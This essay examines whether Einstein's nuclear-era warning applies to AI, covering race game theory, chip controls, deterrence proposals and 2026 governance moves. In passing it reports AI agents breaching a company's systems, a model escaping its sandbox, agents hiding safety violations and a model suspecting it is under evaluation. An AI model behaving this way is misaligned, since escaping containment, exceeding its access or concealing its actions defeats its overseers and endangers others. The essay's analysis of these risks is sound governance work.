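| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

For two companies of the fearful kind, the stakes have changed, because a software company used to lose some customers when its product failed, and now a failure might harm everyone. But they still have the habit of treating a rival's progress as a reason to hurry and leaving repairs until after release. Both companies would most like to slow down together. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to it on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is as likely to race as not will therefore race, and if both think so, both race. Each then gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had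 if both had slowed down, and they run a risk of disaster that neither wanted.

Neither company has made a mistake in its reasoning, and both may fully understand the danger, so the outcome is hard to blame on "modes of thinking." A company that adopted the new thinking by itself would slow down while its rival raced, and would end up with 0. The American and Soviet governments were in a similar position in 1946, when each feared what would happen if it gave up its advantages first. The example does support the need for a change, specifically in what each company can count on the other to do.

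### Which institution?

The right remedy depends on facts that are not in Einstein's sentence. Two fearful companies need only good evidence about each other, so inspectors they both trust could be enough. Companies that want to win would also need a penalty, because they do better by racing even when they are certain the rival has slowed down. With these numbers, a racing penalty slightly above 1 would make them behave like the fearful companies, and one above 2 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did.

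Someone also has to impose the penalty. A national regulator could do it if both companies were in one country. If they were in rival countries, their governments would need a treaty or, as Einstein would have said, an authority above them both. Merging the companies would end the race without a penalty, but it would put a great deal of power in one company.

Nielsen discusses a tax on dangerous AI, which would make companies pay for the risks they impose on others. He admits it would be very hard to set, since recent American administrations could not even agree on the cost of a tonne of carbon emissions, with estimates from under $10 to over $200. For a system able to wipe out humanity, the proper tax would be unlimited, which amounts to a ban. He also wants research into surveillance that could catch catastrophic projects without giving too much power to the people who run it. His example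 is a consortium of DNA synthesis companies that voluntarily screen orders against a list of known pathogens. Its members do about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis, though he says their checks are easy to evade.

People can accept all four steps and still choose opposite policies. One might want a treaty that slows everyone down, while another might want the most careful developer to get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. Einstein and Russell disagreed in much the same way in 1947 over whether to frighten the Soviet Union.

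## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Applying Einstein's sentence to AI requires assuming that AI resembles the bomb in the ways that matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the best guide to research on that assumption and reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She left out those that hardly engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons. This is a sensible way to find out which lessons people draw, but it can't show whether the comparison is sound. Someone who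 thinks nuclear history is irrelevant to AI is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it, so there are probably few outright sceptics among the 43.

Some of these works study scientists' first attempts to control the bomb in the 1940s. Others borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence, or propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A newer group, which Hatz finds quite optimistic, looks at how countries regulate nuclear power stations. It typically concludes that a developer should have to prove that a system is safe enough before going ahead. This requirement is useful, but it is ordinary safety regulation, and Einstein was asking for a much bigger change.

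Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it can give people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, discourage them from repeating plans that failed, and make radical plans respectable enough to discuss. She is right, but these benefits don't show that Einstein's sentence applies to AI. He predicted catastrophe, and his prediction carries over only if AI shares whatever made nuclear weapons dangerous.

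Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempts to control the bomb between 1944 and 1951. They found that radical plans can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough, so political thinking did change quickly after Hiroshima. But much of the support for international control was shallow. Baruch and his team, for example, wanted it only if America made no substantial compromises.

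Zaidi and Dafoe think the 1946 attempt at international control of atomic energy would have failed even with clearer and better informed policymaking. Any handover had to happen in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed bombing targets to them. Zaidi and Dafoe list five circumstances in which control might have succeeded, all unlikely, including a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status and a successful American strike on the Soviet atomic programme. Only one of the five, policymakers who looked much further ahead or feared an arms race far more, is plainly a change in modes of thinking. This is a single episode, and they had far better sources on the American side than on the Soviet one, but it suggests that new thinking alone would not have been enough in 1946.

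### Private firms and a state monopoly

In the 1940s governments owned the bomb and paid for the research. Private companies lead in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected them to push the science forward whatever governments did. Einstein wanted governments to hand their weapons to a higher authority, but that proposal is hard to apply to AI if governments don't have the dangerous systems.

This difference may help, because a government can make companies on its own territory obey the same rule without a world state. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a system can do. A company that mainly fears being left behind would ask for such requirements because they would bind its rivals too. A company that hoped to burden smaller competitors might also ask for them, so the request is weak evidence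 of a change of heart.

National rules don't bind rivals abroad, and they can be counterproductive at home. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

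In 1946, people generally did not depend on atomic bombs for jobs or medicine. AI is already a major commercial technology, so a ban would be expensive, and companies and users would fight it. The planners of 1946 had a milder version of this problem because they hoped for cheap atomic power. The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed international ownership of only the dangerous activities.

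It is harder to draw such a line around AI. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Hatz reports that one lesson from a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is to make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. For AI, that is for now more of a research problem than a policy.

A more serious difference is that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe, who note this, see no obvious point at which the same happens with AI. Deterrence is the best answer to Einstein's claim that armaments can't give security, and it worked partly because each superpower could eventually decide that it had enough weapons. A country that fears a rival's next AI system has no clear point at which to stop.

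Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz also covers, try to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," states would threaten to sabotage the AI infrastructure of any rival that tried to dominate through superintelligence. The weak point is timing, because a nuclear attack is obvious, but a government would have to guess how close its rival's training run was to producing a decisive advantage. If it feared being too late, it would be tempted to strike early. In this respect AI looks worse than the bomb, which makes eighty years without a nuclear war less reassuring.

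### Copied software and counted chips

A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Ord, one of the researchers in the review, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even Los Alamos's level of security would keep rivals only slightly behind, leaving little time for safety research. Critics of an IAEA for AI add that inspectors can weigh uranium, but software changes quickly and is everywhere.

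The usual reply is to control the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why this is feasible:

- Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide.
- Sellers can refuse to supply a chip, whereas it is much harder to keep people away from an algorithm.
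- Regulators can measure computing power and check the figures.
- A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips and the machines that print them.

A government could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, and could join other governments in keeping an international register of chips. More ambitious schemes would limit how many chips can work together, or require several parties to approve a risky run. The researchers who describe these options disagree about which would be desirable.

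They also admit that better algorithms will make the controls less effective. Suppose the number of chips needed for a given ability halves every year. A regulator who starts by watching anyone with 100,000 chips will have to watch anyone with about 3,000 after five years, including many more organisations with harmless purposes. Some dangerous specialised models need little computing power anyway. And once a developer releases a model's trained weights (the numbers that make it work), it is too late to control the chips used to train it, a problem with no real equivalent in nuclear weapons.

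Chip controls can probably gain time but not permanent security, and gaining time may be the realistic aim anyway. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Counting chips also eases the dilemma over inspections, because a count reveals less than an inspection of a bomb factory. But the dilemma remains, because a worried rival will also want to know what the chips are doing.

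### Hiroshima and a disputed danger

By 1946 the world knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but people still disagree about whether AI could cause anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that AI's accident risks can seem subtle or even fantastic.

They seem less far-fetched since the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports a scientific panel's findings on the incident. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a bad goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory." The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to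 treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The incident is evidence that the mechanism is real, but it does not show that the result would be a catastrophe.

Even a visible disaster may not lead governments to agree. After Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments knew what the bomb could do, but they still failed to agree and signed no treaty limiting tests until 1963. Agreement about the danger is useful, but in 1946 it did not make either side less worried about the other.

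There may be even less warning with AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's worry in July that policymakers need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Einstein did not have this problem, because he gave his warning after the proof had come.

### A technology that can act and reason

Inspectors of AI have to worry that a system will behave better while they are watching, which was never a concern with warheads. The United Nations panel warned that training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, and it doubted whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a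 pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

AI's ability to reason might also help people think better, which nuclear technology could never do. Forecasting is a good place to look for evidence, because predictions can be checked against events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points per question in spring 2025. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots.

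If leaders listened to forecasters this good, Buffett's "except how people think" could prove false. But these forecasters built their records on tournament questions, which get clear answers within months. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on whether superintelligent systems will escape control, because nothing like that has happened yet.

Accurate forecasts might not stop a race either. In the earlier example of two companies that fear being left behind, each slows down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a forecaster they both trust announces a 90 percent chance that each will slow down, both do. If the forecaster instead announces a 90 percent chance that each will race, both race. The two forecasts look equally good afterward, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them. Neither forecast would change what companies do if they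 want to win.

### Has thinking about AI stood still?

Developers and governments have changed some of their habits since 2025. OpenAI, for example, slowed down without any law requiring it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also slowed down because of early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

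OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the measures that replaced the pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough), and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

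This looks much like the rule that researchers take from nuclear power, with the large difference that OpenAI both makes the case and judges it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases "an aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI has made real changes to its habits, and a company that pauses twice in two months is not simply racing. But OpenAI can rewrite its own rules, and they give its rivals no reason to slow down.

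The rivals didn't stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also reported that the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it.

In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers commit to stopping at a common limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor their systems. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies cut text into pieces of different sizes, so their scores per piece aren't comparable.

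Two models can predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100, and still get different scores. If one company cuts the passage into 125 pieces and the other cuts it into 150, their models score 0.80 and 0.67 per piece, and the second appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Getting competitors to accept the measurement and keep to it when it puts them at a disadvantage is harder, and so far Pachocki's limit is only a proposal.

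Government testing institutes are new institutions in a fuller sense, because they are outside the companies. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and it was still testing and publishing in December 2026. It started as a testing body without the power to license models or block their release. Its results can embarrass a developer or inform a law, but they don't change a developer's reasons to race if it expects its rivals to do so.

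The United Nations has also set up two bodies. The General Assembly established the scientific panel in August 2025. The panel has 40 independent experts from all regions and has published a preliminary report and the brief on the Hugging Face incident. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026 and brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The panel can give rival governments a common set of facts if they trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies decline when they lose the balance between scientific independence and political legitimacy.

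The panel comes closest to Einstein's view when it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But it assesses evidence and does not carry out inspections. In September 1946, American and Soviet scientists also agreed that there was no technical barrier to controlling atomic energy, but this did not settle the disagreements between their governments.

Competition in AI continues, and OpenAI defends it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent concentrated power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Each of these claims is reasonable, but together they show that OpenAI wants a limit and has strong reasons to keep competing until someone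 else imposes one.

### Warnings without a recipient

In *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It's Missing Everything That Came After*, the sociologist Yashwant Singh argues that AI has had plenty of credible warnings but lacks somebody able to act on them. The warnings have "a thousand senders and no clear receiver." He compares them with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, not the 1946 telegram. The letter reached a government that could mobilise scientists against a known enemy. Warnings about AI go to many governments and companies, and any one of them that slowed down would be worse off immediately, while everyone would share the benefit.

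This is a good description of the incentives, and the developments of 2026 mostly support it. The testing institutes and the UN panel can receive a warning, but neither can make all the leading developers respond to it, and OpenAI could decide only its own response.

The 1939 letter is a strange model for restraint because it asked one government to speed up, which is much easier than asking several to slow down together. Even then, the Manhattan Project didn't begin until more than two years later, in October 1941 by Zaidi and Dafoe's dating. Singh recognises that AI needs the opposite of a Manhattan Project, but he overstates Hiroshima's effect when he says that its clarity "compelled a response." The telegram is the closer precedent, and it suggests that warning those who are able to act isn't enough. Washington and Moscow could both have acted on it, but each had reasons to wait for the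 other. Singh's remedy addresses this problem through agreements between adversaries, with checks that don't depend on goodwill.
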